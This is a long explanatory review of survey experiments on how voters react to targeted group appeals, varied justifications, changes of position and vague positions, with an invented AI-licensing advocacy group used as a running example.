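# How audiences react to targeted appeals, changes of position and vagueness, and what this means for AI safety groups

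## What counts as a targeted appeal, a change of position and a vague one

Candidates, parties and advocacy groups usually need support from people who want different things. They can promise different things to different people, give each audience different reasons for the same policy, change their position, or leave it vague. Political scientists study how audiences react to these tactics, mostly by showing members of the public short texts about invented politicians and asking for their opinion. These reactions also matter to groups that want governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because they talk about children's safety to some people and about jobs, national sovereignty or human extinction to others.

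Political campaigns have made targeted appeals for decades. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes how Ronald Reagan's 1980 presidential campaign used private polls to find positions that he shared with separate constituencies: domestic policy for independents, economic policy for people with high incomes, social policy for born-again Christians and foreign policy for the Republican base. Campaigns can now find the people they want more easily. US states have digitised their voter files, and *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) explains that firms merge such records with consumer and survey data. A campaign can now identify Latino voters or, with lists from the unions, union members.

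Druckman calls a message targeted only when there is a deliberate match between some feature of the audience and the message, the speaker or the setting. An organisation that emails a list of parents the same text it would send to anybody is not targeting its message in this sense.

### Five things a speaker can do

An imaginary group wants the government to require companies to get a license before releasing their most capable AI systems. It speaks to parents, trade unions and conservatives.

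| What the group does | What its speakers might say |
| --- | --- |
| Promises to serve one group (a group appeal) | To unions: "We will stand up for union members." |
| Gives different reasons for one policy (different justifications) | "License advanced AI", to parents because chatbots can harm children, to unions because employers will use it to replace workers, to conservatives because the nation should control its own future |
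| Takes incompatible positions at the same time | To parents: "Every chatbot should need a licence." To conservatives: "No chatbot should need a licence." |
| Changes position over time (repositioning) | To everyone last year: "Voluntary standards are enough." To everyone this year: "Companies should need a licence." |
| Stays vague (ambiguity) | To everyone: "Advanced AI needs sensible rules." |

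A group appeal is a statement that a candidate, party or organisation will serve or speak for a named social group. Dassonneville, Stubager and Thau (2025), in *How group appeals shape candidate support*, call a group appeal symbolic if it contains no policy. One of their examples of a group appeal is the British Labour Party's claim, in its 2019 manifesto, that its founders meant to give working-class people a voice. The target audience is the people a message is meant for, and the non-target audience is anyone else who hears it. An organisation can stand up for both parents and union members, but a parent who hears the promise to union members may wonder which group comes first.

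When someone gives different audiences different justifications, the policy stays the same and only the reason for it changes. Peterson and Simonovits (2017), in *Costly Values*, distinguish justifications based on evidence from those based on values, and study both for a politician's position on tax. In practice, justifications and group appeals overlap. For example, "license AI to protect workers' jobs" gives a reason for a law and also makes a promise to workers. An experimenter can separate the two, but someone writing a leaflet usually doesn't want to.

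A group's positions are incompatible if no single law could satisfy everything it has told its audiences. In that case, at least one audience has a false idea of what the group will ask for. If one law could satisfy all of it, the group has only varied its reasons or its promises.

Repositioning also involves two conflicting positions, but the speaker holds them one after the other, and every audience can know the current one. In everyday speech, a "flip-flop" often means switching back and forth several times, but most of the experiments test a single switch.

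Vagueness here means what Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, call ambiguity, which is a property of what a politician has stated. They separate it from uncertainty, which is a state of mind in the listener. A mother may be unsure what the licensing group wants because she has never come across its precise bill or because its spokesman was vague, and only the vagueness is the group's choice.

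Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Nasr (2023), in *Varieties of Ambiguity*, counts changes of position as a form of ambiguity, and mentions inconsistent messages to different audiences as another way for parties to hide where they stand. His example of an open contradiction is Labour's offer, during the Brexit debate, of a choice between staying in the European Union and leaving with a "sensible deal". One could also read that as a fairly clear promise of a referendum, so the label depends a good deal on who is applying it. Cahill and Stone use an even broader definition, which includes candidates who merely emphasise different priorities. A conference paper, *Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones?* (2023), more usefully distinguishes vagueness, meaning generalities without precision, from inconsistency, meaning conflicting cues about the position. The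 distinction matters in practice because a vague group can tell every audience exactly the same thing, so audiences who compared what they had heard would find no contradiction.

### Why real campaigns are poor evidence

Comparing what campaigns send out with how the recipients vote is a poor way to learn how audiences react, mainly because campaigns choose who hears what. Hersh and Schaffner quote Hal Malchow's handbook on political targeting, in which he advises campaigns to work out which audience is most receptive to a message and then select the most likely individuals. Suppose the licensing group mails its leaflet about children to parents who have already signed a petition against phones in schools, and a poll then finds that these parents favour licensing more than other parents do. The leaflet may have persuaded them, or it may have had no effect, since they were worried about technology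 before it arrived.

Vagueness raises the same problem, with errors that run in both directions and may not cancel out. Tomz and Van Houweling point out that politicians avoid being vague in front of audiences that would punish it, so the vagueness researchers observe is disproportionately the kind that does little harm. People also pay more attention to candidates they already like, and so learn more about their positions. A researcher who finds that voters prefer the candidates they know most about may then blame vagueness for a dislike that came first, and overstate the harm it does. Admirers of a vague candidate may also assume he shares their views and report that his position is clear, which hides any support he gained by being vague.

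Records are also sparse. Campaigns generally do not publish their direct mail. Scholars who obtain some usually cannot tell who received it, and voters do not reliably remember which campaigns contacted them.

### How a survey experiment measures a penalty

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a short text, so the campaign doesn't choose who reads which message. Everyone answers the same questionnaire. With enough respondents, the groups that read different versions are similar in age, party and even traits that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their answers must then come from the text or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone would tend to produce.

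To test the licensing group's appeal, a researcher might ask two thousand adults about themselves, including whether they belong to a union. Half of them, picked at random, then read that an organisation wants the government to license advanced AI. The other half read the same sentence followed by a promise to stand up for union members. Everyone then rates the organisation. The researcher takes the average rating from people who read the promise and subtracts the average from people who did not, once for union members and once for everyone else. The difference among union members is what the promise gained with its target audience. A negative difference among everyone else is a non-target penalty, which is the support a speaker loses among people outside the group that a message addresses.

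Ratings come in several forms. Dassonneville and colleagues ask how highly respondents think of a candidate, from 0 (very poorly) to 10 (very highly). Hersh and Schaffner ask how likely respondents would be to vote for a fictional congressional candidate named Williams, from 0 to 100. Multiplying the first rating by ten does not make it equivalent to the second, because people can think better of a candidate without becoming more likely to vote for him. To compare effects across scales, researchers can restate them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Ratings of Williams had a standard deviation of 33 points, so a fall of 10 points would be about 0.3 of a standard deviation. In Tomz and Van Houweling's main test, respondents choose between a vague candidate and a precise one instead of rating them, and the outcome is the percentage who pick the vague one.

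These experiments cannot measure the leakage rate, the share of the non-target audience that ends up seeing a targeted message, because the researcher deliberately shows non-members the promise to unions. Their answers show how much they mind the promise once they have read it, but not how many of them would have seen it outside the survey. That number matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to make the promise. Druckman therefore treats observers as a separate party to political targeting, alongside the speaker and the intended receiver.

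### The comparison condition

A penalty is measured against a baseline, so whether a message shows a loss or a gain can depend on the baseline chosen. In an invented example, people who do not belong to a union rate three versions of the licensing text out of 100. They give 50 to the bare statement that the organisation wants licensing, 62 to a version that adds a promise to protect everyone, and 54 to a version that instead adds a promise to stand up for union members. The promise to union members therefore rates 8 points lower than the general promise but 4 points higher than no promise.

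Real studies differ in this way. Hersh and Schaffner compare promises to narrower groups with a promise to work hard for "the middle class", a baseline they chose because so many Americans see themselves as middle class. In a January 2011 *Washington Post* poll that they cite, 86% of adults placed themselves in the middle, upper-middle or lower-middle class. Their baseline is therefore close to a promise to everybody, and probably a popular one. Dassonneville and colleagues use a control group that reads only basic facts about the candidate, such as the party. Because of these different baselines, the two studies could report opposite reactions from people outside the group even if those people felt the same way in both.

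The right baseline depends on what the speaker would otherwise have done. If the licensing group has room for only one paragraph on its home page, a promise to unions replaces a promise to everyone, and the 8-point loss is the relevant figure. If the group is deciding whether to add any promise to a bare statement of its policy, the 4-point gain is more relevant. Druckman wants researchers to explain their choice of comparison, since "the message worked" can mean that it did better than no message or better than a message made for somebody else.

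### Two reasons an audience might react

If people outside the unions do rate the group lower, one explanation is that they have learned something about future policy. Hersh and Schaffner suggest that listeners may treat an appeal as a cue to what a politician would support in office, and may also conclude that the politician would put the named group's concerns before other people's. A shopkeeper who hears the promise to unions might expect the licensing bill to gain a chapter on staffing levels, and she could dislike that without thinking anyone dishonest. Her reaction depends on proximity, meaning how close the speaker's position is to her own.

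The other explanation is that the message has changed her view of the speaker's character. Tomz and Van Houweling cite Campbell's 1983 conjecture that ambiguity can make a candidate look "evasive or spineless". A listener who would accept every policy a vague statement allows might still dislike someone who will not pick one. But Tomz and Van Houweling also note that some voters may see a broad position as a sign of flexibility, and like it.

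Most of these tactics involve both explanations, policy and character. Listeners may judge the character of a speaker who gives different audiences different reasons for the same policy, but each reason also gives them a hint of what else the speaker wants. If the licensing group tells conservatives that AI offends against religious duty, a secular parent who hears of it may still like the bill but worry about what the group will propose next. Incompatible positions do damage in both ways, because an audience that finds out can no longer tell which policy the speaker really supports and has good reason to call the speaker a liar. A vague statement leaves people to guess at the policy, and they may assume it is one they hope for or one they fear.

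Researchers have a couple of ways to separate the two. The direct one is to ask people, as Doherty, Dowling and Miller do in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (2016). They collect both an overall evaluation of a politician who has changed position and ratings of that politician's character.

The other way is to choose the comparison carefully. Suppose the licensing group opposed licences last year and supports them now, and the listener has wanted them all along. If the listener rates it lower than a group that has always supported licences, that looks like a character penalty, meaning support lost because a change of position makes the speaker look dishonest, weak or incompetent, whatever the new position is. Comparing it with a group that still opposes licences tests whether moving closer to the listener gained more support than the change lost. Gooch (2022) warns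 that an experiment which only compares changing with staying consistent misses other influences on the reaction, including the justification for the change, how recent it was, and how near the new position is to the listener's own. Even the comparison with the long-standing supporter does not fully isolate the character penalty, because a listener may doubt that a group which has switched once will stick to its new position. That is a worry about future policy, even though it starts from a judgement of character.

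## American voters hear promises made to another group

For their first experiment, Hersh and Schaffner invented a congressional candidate named Williams and described him to 2,500 American adults in a national online survey in October 2010, just before the midterm elections. Each respondent read one of eight descriptions, which gave only Williams's party (Democrat or Republican) and his vow to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents then rated him from 0 to 100.

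Williams did best when he promised to work for the middle class, with an average rating near the midpoint of the scale whichever party he belonged to. Most of the narrower promises lowered his average to about 30. His party made much difference only when he made the promise to religious conservatives, after which he averaged 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat. After the middle-class promise, the ratings formed a high cluster and a low one, because people liked a candidate from their own party and disliked one from the other. After most of the narrower promises, the high cluster disappeared, so Williams seems to have lost many supporters in his own party.

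### Members and outsiders

These averages include both the people Williams named and everyone else. To separate them, Hersh and Schaffner ran a regression on 1,791 respondents, holding party loyalty constant. They counted born-again Christians, 32% of the sample, as religious conservatives. Current union members made up 7% and Hispanics 7%. The changes below are sums of the regression coefficients, in points on the 100-point scale. Each compares a promise to the named group with the same candidate's promise to the middle class.

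| Promise to | Williams's party | Change among members | Change among everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious conservatives | Republican | +22.6 | −29.8 |
| Religious conservatives | Democrat | −9.7 | −35.9 |
| Latinos | Republican | +17.5 | −22.2 |
| Latinos | Democrat | 0.0 | −19.1 |
| Unions | Republican | −13.4 | −21.6 |
| Unions | Democrat | +6.4 | −18.3 |

Outsiders rated Williams lower in every row. The penalties were large, but party still mattered more. When Williams was a Democrat, strong Democrats rated him at 56 on average and strong Republicans at 13, a gap of 43 points.

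Only the first of the three gains among members is clearly more than chance. A born-again Christian with no party leaning would rate the Republican Williams at about 47 after the middle-class promise and about 70 after the promise to religious conservatives. Hersh and Schaffner suspect that this promise worked because it added information to the party label. Born-again Christians know that some Republicans care little for their agenda, so a Republican who names them is telling them that he does care. Union members may already assume that a Democrat will work for them, and born-again Christians may not believe a Democrat who says he will.

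They also suggest that Latinos and union members may not identify with their group strongly enough to be moved by a promise made to it. Druckman cites some support for this in his review. In a study by Jackson of the 2006 election for governor of California, messages about Latino support for the Democrat made him more popular with Latino Republicans and independents, specifically those with a strong Latino identity.

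Campaigns may aim such promises at activists or at people without a firm party, so an average over all group members could hide the effect. Hersh and Schaffner checked both. They counted as activists the roughly one-third of the sample who had gone to a political meeting, put up a sign, worked for a campaign or given money that year. Among activists, the Republican's promise to religious conservatives gained nearly 40 points with born-again Christians, and no other promise clearly gained anything with the group it was aimed at. Among independents and people who only lean towards a party, the same promise gained about 27 points.

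*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), the article that came out of this work, reaches a similar conclusion from several survey experiments. Voters rarely preferred the targeted promise to the general one, and those who received it by mistake penalized the candidate enough to cancel the benefit of targeting. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* describes a version that covered gun owners and people in union households as well as Latinos and born-again Christians. In this version, Williams pledged either to "represent the interests of Latinos in Congress" or to work hard for the middle class. Latinos gave him about the same rating either way. Non-Latinos who read the pledge to Latinos rated him about 25 points lower than those who read the general one, close to the drop of about 20 in 2010. The large penalty among outsiders therefore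 appeared in more than one survey, but the Republican's 17.5-point gain among Latinos may well be specific to one survey.

### How much leakage cancels the gain

A campaign can't keep every promise private, so it needs to know how many people outside the targeted group can hear a promise before the promise does more harm than good. The 2010 figures are enough for a rough estimate.

Let g be the target group's share of all voters and q the leakage rate. Suppose the campaign reaches every member of the group, and anyone who does not see the targeted promise hears the middle-class one instead. The candidate's average rating then changes by

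g × gain − (1 − g) × q × loss

where the gain is the rise among members and the loss is the fall among outsiders who see the message. The promise breaks even when the two terms are equal. Solving for q gives the break-even leakage rate:

q* = (g × gain) / ((1 − g) × loss)

The Republican gains more than he loses from his promise to religious conservatives as long as fewer than about 36% of voters outside that group see it, which is (0.32 × 22.6) / (0.68 × 29.8). For his promise to Latinos, the limit is (0.07 × 17.5) / (0.93 × 22.2), or about 6%.

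Most of that difference comes from the size of the groups, because a promise to a small group can win over few people and annoy many. In a district where 40% of voters were Latino, the same gain and loss would give a break-even rate of about 53%. If only half the group receives the message, the break-even rate halves. If the promise gains nothing among members, as with the Democrat's promise to Latinos, any leakage to outsiders loses votes overall.

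Some leakage comes from bad data. Hersh told the magazine he estimated that 25% of the people campaigns target as Latino do not identify as Latino. One campaign database listed Hersh himself as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish. His 25% is a share of recipients, while the leakage rate is a share of non-Latinos. If a campaign with that error rate reached every Latino in an electorate that was 7% Latino, it would also reach about 2.5% of the non-Latinos. That is below 6%, so database errors alone would not cancel a 17.5-point gain. But if the true gain was zero, as the later experiment suggests, those errors would make the promise a net loss.

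The rest of the leakage comes from outsiders who see a message because they use the same media. Lapan (2019) points out in the *Fortune* article *The New White Flight* that John Kennedy and Ronald Reagan could largely reach Latino voters through outlets that served Latinos. Campaigns now increasingly reach them on the same platforms as everyone else. A rival can also increase leakage by buying advertisements that show outsiders what the candidate promised.

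The sum leaves out turnout. Hersh and Schaffner acknowledge that they measured persuasion, whereas many scholars think the main purpose of targeting is to get existing supporters to vote. If a message gets a born-again Christian who already backed Williams to vote, Williams gains a vote that would not show up in ratings of him. Targeting can also lower turnout. According to Druckman, *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* (Endres, 2020) studied messages about policy from Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Democrats and independents who agreed with Romney on the issue in the message became more likely to vote for him or to stay at home. Republicans who disagreed with it became somewhat more likely to stay at home, so a misdirected message can lose a candidate the votes of people who would never switch parties.

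The formula also measures changes in ratings rather than votes. If a Democrat lowers a Republican candidate's rating from 25 to 5, it counts all 20 points as a loss, even though the candidate probably hasn't lost a vote. It also assumes that the outsiders who see a message are typical of outsiders in general. People who hear about a promise to religious conservatives from a neighbour at church will probably mind it less than average. But a rival who gets hold of a leaflet containing the promise will show it to the people likely to mind it most.

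A campaign could choose a message that suits an audience without naming it, aiming to lose less support when other voters hear the message rather than to keep them from hearing it. Druckman describes work by Tappin and colleagues, who tested many messages in advance and matched them to people by traits such as age, party and moral values. In one study, the matched messages were about 70% more persuasive than the single message that worked best overall. In another, which used different advertisements and traits, they were no more persuasive than the best single message. Druckman thinks matched messages are less likely to backfire because they need not mention anybody's group.

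### Was the middle-class promise too popular?

The break-even rates depend heavily on the baseline, and Hersh and Schaffner had no version in which Williams promised nothing. Among outsiders, the Republican lost almost the same amount for naming Latinos (22.2 points) as for naming unions (21.6 points), though the two have little in common as political causes. This suggests that outsiders marked him down partly because the middle-class promise was missing.

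Suppose the middle-class promise was worth 10 points with everybody, compared with no promise. Then, also compared with no promise, the Republican's promise to religious conservatives would gain 32.6 points among members and lose 19.8 among outsiders, and the break-even leakage rate would rise from 36% to more than three-quarters. For the promise to Latinos, it would rise from 6% to 17%. If the middle-class promise was worth 20 points, both promises would gain the candidate support overall even if every voter heard them. The 2010 data don't show which of these values is closest to the truth. Hersh and Schaffner's conclusion that the candidate always lost support among outsiders is well supported only for a candidate who would otherwise have promised something to nearly everyone, as many candidates would.

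A lesser worry is that about a third of the sample chose "not sure" instead of giving a rating, and Hersh and Schaffner dropped them. The share who did so did not differ significantly between the eight versions, so dropping them probably did not bias the comparison much. But the results describe people who were willing to judge a man on his party and one sentence. Those who wanted to know more may react less strongly to a single promise.

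The Latino and union results come from very few people. Seven per cent of 1,791 is about 125, or roughly 16 for each version of Williams. Among the independents and leaners there would be only about six Hispanics per version. The Republican's promise to Latinos gained 17.5 points among Hispanics as a whole but lost about 47 among Hispanic independents. Hersh and Schaffner treat this loss as statistically secure, but such a large reversal in so small a subgroup is more likely due to chance. The sample included several times as many born-again Christians, and the gain among them appears in every version of the analysis.

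The wording of the promises may also affect how voters react. Williams offered to work for "unions", which are organisations, and union members can value their job protections without liking their union. "Religious conservatives" refers to a set of opinions as well as a group. Outsiders who heard that promise could reasonably guess his views on abortion, so part of the 29.8-point loss may reflect disagreement about policy rather than resentment that he had put another group first.

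### White Democrats and outreach to Latinos

Ostfeld's *The New White Flight?* (2019) uses comparisons that avoid some of these problems. She studied how white Democrats react when they learn that their party's presidential candidate is courting Latinos, running one experiment during the 2012 campaign and two during the 2016 campaign. All participants were non-Latino white adults.

*White Democrats less likely to support presidential candidates who court Latino voters*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a study by Ostfeld. In June 2012, 578 people, about half of them Democrats or Democratic-leaning, each watched one of two real 30-second advertisements from Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. The advertisements had the same pictures and meaning, but one was entirely in English and the other mixed English with Spanish and had English subtitles. White Democrats who saw the one with Spanish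 rated Obama about 11 percentage points less favourably than those who saw the English one. White Republicans rated him low after either.

The 2016 experiments used a news headline instead of an advertisement. In mid-October, 343 people saw the home page of a news website with either "Hillary Courts Latino Voters" or "Hillary Courts Undecided Voters" as the main headline. White Democrats who saw the first were almost 10 points less likely to say they would support Clinton than those who saw the second. Ostfeld repeated the test with 269 people on 31 October, eight days before the election, and added questions about Donald Trump. White Democrats who saw the headline about Latinos were about 9 points less likely to say they would vote for Clinton and about 11 points more likely to choose Trump. Most of those who turned away from Clinton seem to have switched to Trump rather than to a minor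 candidate or no one.

The two headlines are a better comparison than the middle-class promise because both show Clinton courting a group other than committed Democrats, and only the group differs. They are also closer to a real leak. Most outsiders who learn of a targeted appeal will hear from a journalist or an opponent that the candidate is after a particular group's votes, rather than read the appeal itself. Readers' support fell even though the headlines mentioned no policy and gave no reason for one (Peterson and Simonovits tested misdirected reasons separately).

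The samples are small. If about half of the 269 people in the last experiment were Democrats, as in 2012, about 65 of them saw each headline, and 9 points is a difference of about six people. The evidence is more persuasive taken together, because the effect went in the same direction in all three experiments, across two candidates, two kinds of material and three separate samples. The losses of 9 to 11 points are also about half of what the Democratic Williams lost among non-Latinos for his promise to Latinos. The scales differ, but one would expect smaller effects for Obama and Clinton because people already knew a great deal about them.

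Ostfeld thinks white Democrats react to news of outreach to Latinos because it changes which racial groups people associate with each party, not because they object to targeting as such. She compares this with the movement of white voters to the Republicans after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. If she is right, the penalty is specific to race and party in America, and a headline about Clinton courting nurses or veterans might not have reduced her support at all. The experiments did not test such a headline, so they do not show whether readers were reacting to outreach to Latinos in particular or to any group they did not belong to.

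She told *Fortune* that Bernie Sanders had handled the problem well by talking about what immigrants share with the white working class and about protecting all workers. The idea is plausible, but her experiments did not test it.

### Real advertisements in two languages

Flores and Coppock (2018), in *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements*, ran a larger test of outreach in Spanish and measured the reactions of both the targeted voters and other voters. They found three politicians who had each recorded nearly the same advertisement in English and in Spanish: Jeb Bush, a Republican candidate for president in 2016, and two candidates for Congress, the Democrat Filemon Vela in Texas and the Republican Mike Coffman in Colorado. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data. Each experiment included more than 1,600 bilingual Latinos, enough to measure a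 gain too small to detect among the 125 or so Hispanics in Hersh and Schaffner's study.

Seeing the Spanish version rather than the English one raised bilinguals' support for Bush and Vela by only 4.9 points each, and did not raise their support for Coffman. Flores and Coppock also showed the two congressional advertisements to about 1,340 people who spoke English but not Spanish. Among them, the Spanish version lowered support for Coffman by 18.7 points. Support for Vela was 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

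So English speakers who saw a Spanish advertisement became much less willing to vote for Coffman, but were about as willing to vote for Vela as before. Flores and Coppock suspect that Coffman's Republican supporters account for the difference. The viewers of Vela's advertisement were still 15 points less likely to think he cared about people like them, almost the same drop as for Coffman. People can evidently feel that a candidate is not talking to them and support him anyway. Part of the reaction must also have come from viewers not understanding what either man was saying. But the white Democrats in Ostfeld's study had subtitles, and they still became less favourable towards Obama.

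The break-even calculation gives quite a different result for Vela than for Williams. If the 2-point loss is real, the Spanish advertisement produces a net gain even when every voter sees it, provided that bilinguals make up at least 29% of an electorate of bilinguals and English speakers. With Coffman's figures it never does, because there is no gain to offset the loss.

Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, also found that a candidate could gain or lose from reaching the wrong audience, depending on the messages. He showed 1,137 American adults various sets of messages from a fictional Senate candidate, which he based on a real campaign's emails and television advertisements. A real campaign email usually contains policies and arguments, some of which will appeal to people outside the intended audience, whereas Williams's one-sentence vow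 gave outsiders nothing like that.

People outside the named group can include likely supporters of the cause. Druckman cites work by Bonilla and Tillery on the Black Lives Matter movement, which resembles an advocacy group more than a candidate. Messages that tied the movement to Black feminists or LGBTQ+ people lowered overall willingness to take part, particularly among Black men, who were part of the movement's natural constituency. The choice of group therefore seems to matter a good deal. Researchers who have compared many groups in Britain and Germany explain much of the variation in reactions by deservingness, the belief that a group has less than it ought to have.

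## British and German voters hear appeals to workers, the young, the countryside and the city

Williams lost support among outsiders whichever group he named. Later experiments, most of them in Europe, found much smaller non-target penalties and often none.

### The working class in Denmark and the United States

Robison, Stubager and colleagues (2021), in *Does Class-Based Campaigning Work?*, invented a candidate for the Danish parliament and another for the US House of Representatives. Each was presented as a member of his country's main left-wing or main right-wing party. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,025 Danes in June 2017, and 1,884 Americans took part in March 2018 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A control group learned only the candidate's name and party. A second group also read him complain that the upper middle class had received too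 much attention and say that it was time to prioritise working-class people "like construction workers and cleaners". A third group read him side with the upper middle class instead. None of the texts contained a policy.

The table shows how much each promise changed the candidate's rating, in points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with no promise. Before reading about him, respondents had said which class they belonged to.

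| Candidate | Promise to the working class: change among the working class | Change among the upper middle class | Promise to the upper middle class: change among the working class | Change among the upper middle class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish left | +2.1 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Danish right | +3.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| US Democrat | +1.9 | +0.1 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| US Republican | +3.1 | +1.5 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

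Working-class people rated the candidate higher for the promise made to them, and the gain was larger when the candidate was on the right. Robison and colleagues suggest that an unexpected promise may be more convincing because the candidate seems to risk more by making it. Upper-middle-class people barely reacted, even though the candidate had just complained about the attention their class got. The one exception, a 1.5-point gain for the Republican, is shaky. Only about 55 upper-middle-class Americans read each version about him, and the gain fell to 0.6 points, well within chance, when they were asked how likely they were to vote for him. The promise wasn't aimed at people who called themselves middle class either, but they rated the candidate about 1 to 1.6 points higher for it.

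The promise to the upper middle class did produce a large non-target penalty. Working-class people rated the candidate who made it between 1.1 and 3 points lower. Upper-middle-class Americans also rated him lower, although he had promised to put them first.

Upper-middle-class Danes noticed that the promise to workers was not for them. On a similar scale, they rated the candidate almost a point lower on whether he cared about people like them and would listen to them. But their overall rating of him hardly changed, as with the English speakers who saw Vela's Spanish advertisement. Sympathy for workers may be part of the reason. In a smaller survey, upper-middle-class people rated the working class 7.2 out of 10 for likeability on average, close to the 7.6 average among all respondents.

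Another Danish experiment, with 1,506 people, tested a left-wing candidate who promised to prioritise the working class, to cut taxes on incomes below 300,000 kroner, or both. Working-class people became 1.9 points more likely to vote for him after the promise to prioritise them, 1.6 points after the tax cut and 1.5 points after both. Among the upper middle class, the likelihood changed by 0.4 points at most. So the promise worked about as well without a policy as with one, and the upper middle class did not seem to mind the policy either.

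### Two British studies

Class may be a special case, since politicians have courted workers for more than a century and voters are used to it. Dassonneville and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the class experiments, therefore tested appeals to other groups as well. In January 2021 they surveyed 1,500 British adults about David or Susan Smith, a Labour or Conservative candidate for the House of Commons. The control group read only this description, while everyone else also read a statement structured like the Danish and American ones. In the version for workers, Smith said that "too much attention has been given to businesses", that politicians should prioritise workers, and that he or she would better represent their interests. The other versions set rural areas and small towns against big cities, people without degrees against graduates, and young people against the elderly.

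*The Effectiveness of Group Appeals* (Dassonneville, Stubager and Thau, 2022), an earlier draft of the article, gives the full estimates. The changes below are in points out of 10, compared with the candidate who promised nothing.

| Promise to | Change among members | Change among everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| People in rural areas and small towns | +1.4 | +0.5 (could be chance) |
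| People without a degree | +1.1 | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Young people | +0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |

The gain among working-class people is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for a couple of sentences about a stranger. People outside the working class also liked the promise to workers, though less. If both groups respond well, every extra listener helps the candidate, so there is no equivalent of the break-even leakage rate from the American data.

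The promise to young people failed with both audiences. Adults under 35 did not clearly reward it and older people punished it, with most of the loss coming from those over 65. However, Smith had told these respondents that the elderly were getting too much attention. A pensioner who disliked that may have had nothing against young people. (The promise was also about young adults, so it reveals little about appeals on behalf of children, which AI campaigns often make.)

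Respondents also said how likely they were to vote for Smith. On this question, the gains among group members were smaller, and the first three promises no longer appeared to help Smith among outsiders, though they did not hurt either. The promise to the young still reduced Smith's support among older people. Ratings out of 10 may therefore make outsiders look a little more welcoming than they would be at an election.

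The second study, in June 2022, had 3,200 respondents and a preregistered analysis plan. About a third rated one candidate, described only by party. The rest rated seven candidates in random order. Six of these each promised to prioritise one group "more" and to represent it better: the working class, people in rural areas and small towns, people without a degree, women, the elderly or ethnic minorities. The seventh promised to represent everyone. No candidate mentioned a rival group this time. A pilot with 1,002 people had found that naming the upper middle class as a rival did not detectably change how well people received a promise to the working class.

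All six promises raised the candidate's rating among members of the group they targeted, by between 0.8 points (people without a degree) and 1.8 points (the elderly). None lowered it among people outside the group. The average gain was 1.2 points among members and 0.6 among everyone else. People under 65 liked the promise to the elderly, so promises to one age group do not necessarily annoy others. But the second study dropped the promise to young people, and the pilot tested rival groups only for class, so it is still unclear how much of the earlier penalty was due to the appeal to the young and how much to the complaint about the old.

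### Deservingness and strength of identity

Dassonneville and colleagues thought that identity and deservingness might explain why some people welcome a promise that others resent. For example, a woman who thinks of herself first as a city person might resent a promise to the countryside more than a neighbour who rarely thinks about where she lives. Before the experiment, respondents rated how important their class, age, gender and so on were to their sense of who they were. To measure deservingness, the researchers also asked them whether each group had better or worse living conditions than it deserved, on a scale from 0 (much better) to 10 (much worse), with 5 meaning about right.

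Identity made a modest difference. Among members, the gain rose from about 1.0 point for people who considered the trait unimportant to 1.4 for those who considered it very important, though this increase could be due to chance. Among outsiders, the gain shrank from 1.0 point to 0.1 as their own identity became more important to them. This decline is statistically significant, but even the strongest identifiers did not punish the candidate on average. Outsiders with a strong identity of their own showed signs of punishing the candidate only for the promise to ethnic minorities.

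How deserving respondents thought the group was mattered far more. Outsiders who rated a group's deservingness at 0 scored the candidate who named it 1.8 points lower than one who made no promise, and outsiders who rated it at 10 scored him 2 points higher. The penalty was statistically clear wherever outsiders rated the group at 4 or below. Members followed almost the same pattern, from 0.7 points lower to 2.4 points higher, although hardly any of them rated their own group near 0. On average, respondents considered the working class the most deserving, followed by the elderly and ethnic minorities, and the upper middle class the least. This ordering fits the Danish and American results well.

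These figures are weaker evidence than the averages, because nobody can randomly assign a belief about who deserves what. People who think ethnic minorities are badly treated differ from those who don't in their party and much else. Dassonneville and colleagues checked whether people simply reward promises to groups they like. Liking did matter, but deservingness still predicted reactions after they took it into account. They did not try to change anyone's view of a group and then measure the reaction to a promise, which would be a better test.

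In *Social group appeals in party rhetoric*, Huber, Meyer and Wagner (2023) ran two survey experiments on support for policies rather than candidates, adding statements for or against a group to a policy position. They expected a friendly mention to raise support among people who like the group and a hostile one to lower it, with the reverse among people who dislike the group. Naming groups changed opinions substantially and drove them further apart. Linking a policy to a group can therefore lose some people who would have accepted the policy on its own. The average effect among people outside the group can hide this loss, since an average of zero may mean either that nobody reacted or that positive and negative reactions cancelled out.

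### City dwellers who dislike appeals to the city

Nearly all the successful promises named groups that many people consider unfairly treated. Haffert, Palmtag and Schraff (2024) argue in *When Group Appeals Backfire* that this made promises to groups look more effective than they are. They suggest that people on the winning side of a social divide do not want politicians, even those on their side, to draw attention to it. They tested this on the divide between town and country in Germany and England in September 2021.

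Their candidate was David Williams, an office clerk with two children and no stated party, who coached young people at a sports club. In the control version, he wanted to be "a voice for everyone in our country". In the other versions, he said that either big cities or rural areas had received too much attention, and promised the other a voice, investment in jobs and infrastructure, or support for its way of life. City residents read only promises to cities and rural residents only promises to rural areas, so this survey measured only how people react to promises aimed at their own group.

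Rural Germans rated Williams 0.6 points higher out of 10 when he defended their way of life and 0.5 points higher when he offered them a voice. Promising investment raised his rating by 0.3 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Rural English voters rated him higher only when he defended their way of life, by 0.5 points. City residents in both countries rated him about 0.7 points lower when he promised their cities investment or support for their way of life, and about 1.1 points lower when he offered them a voice. Those with a strong urban identity reacted less negatively, but still not positively.

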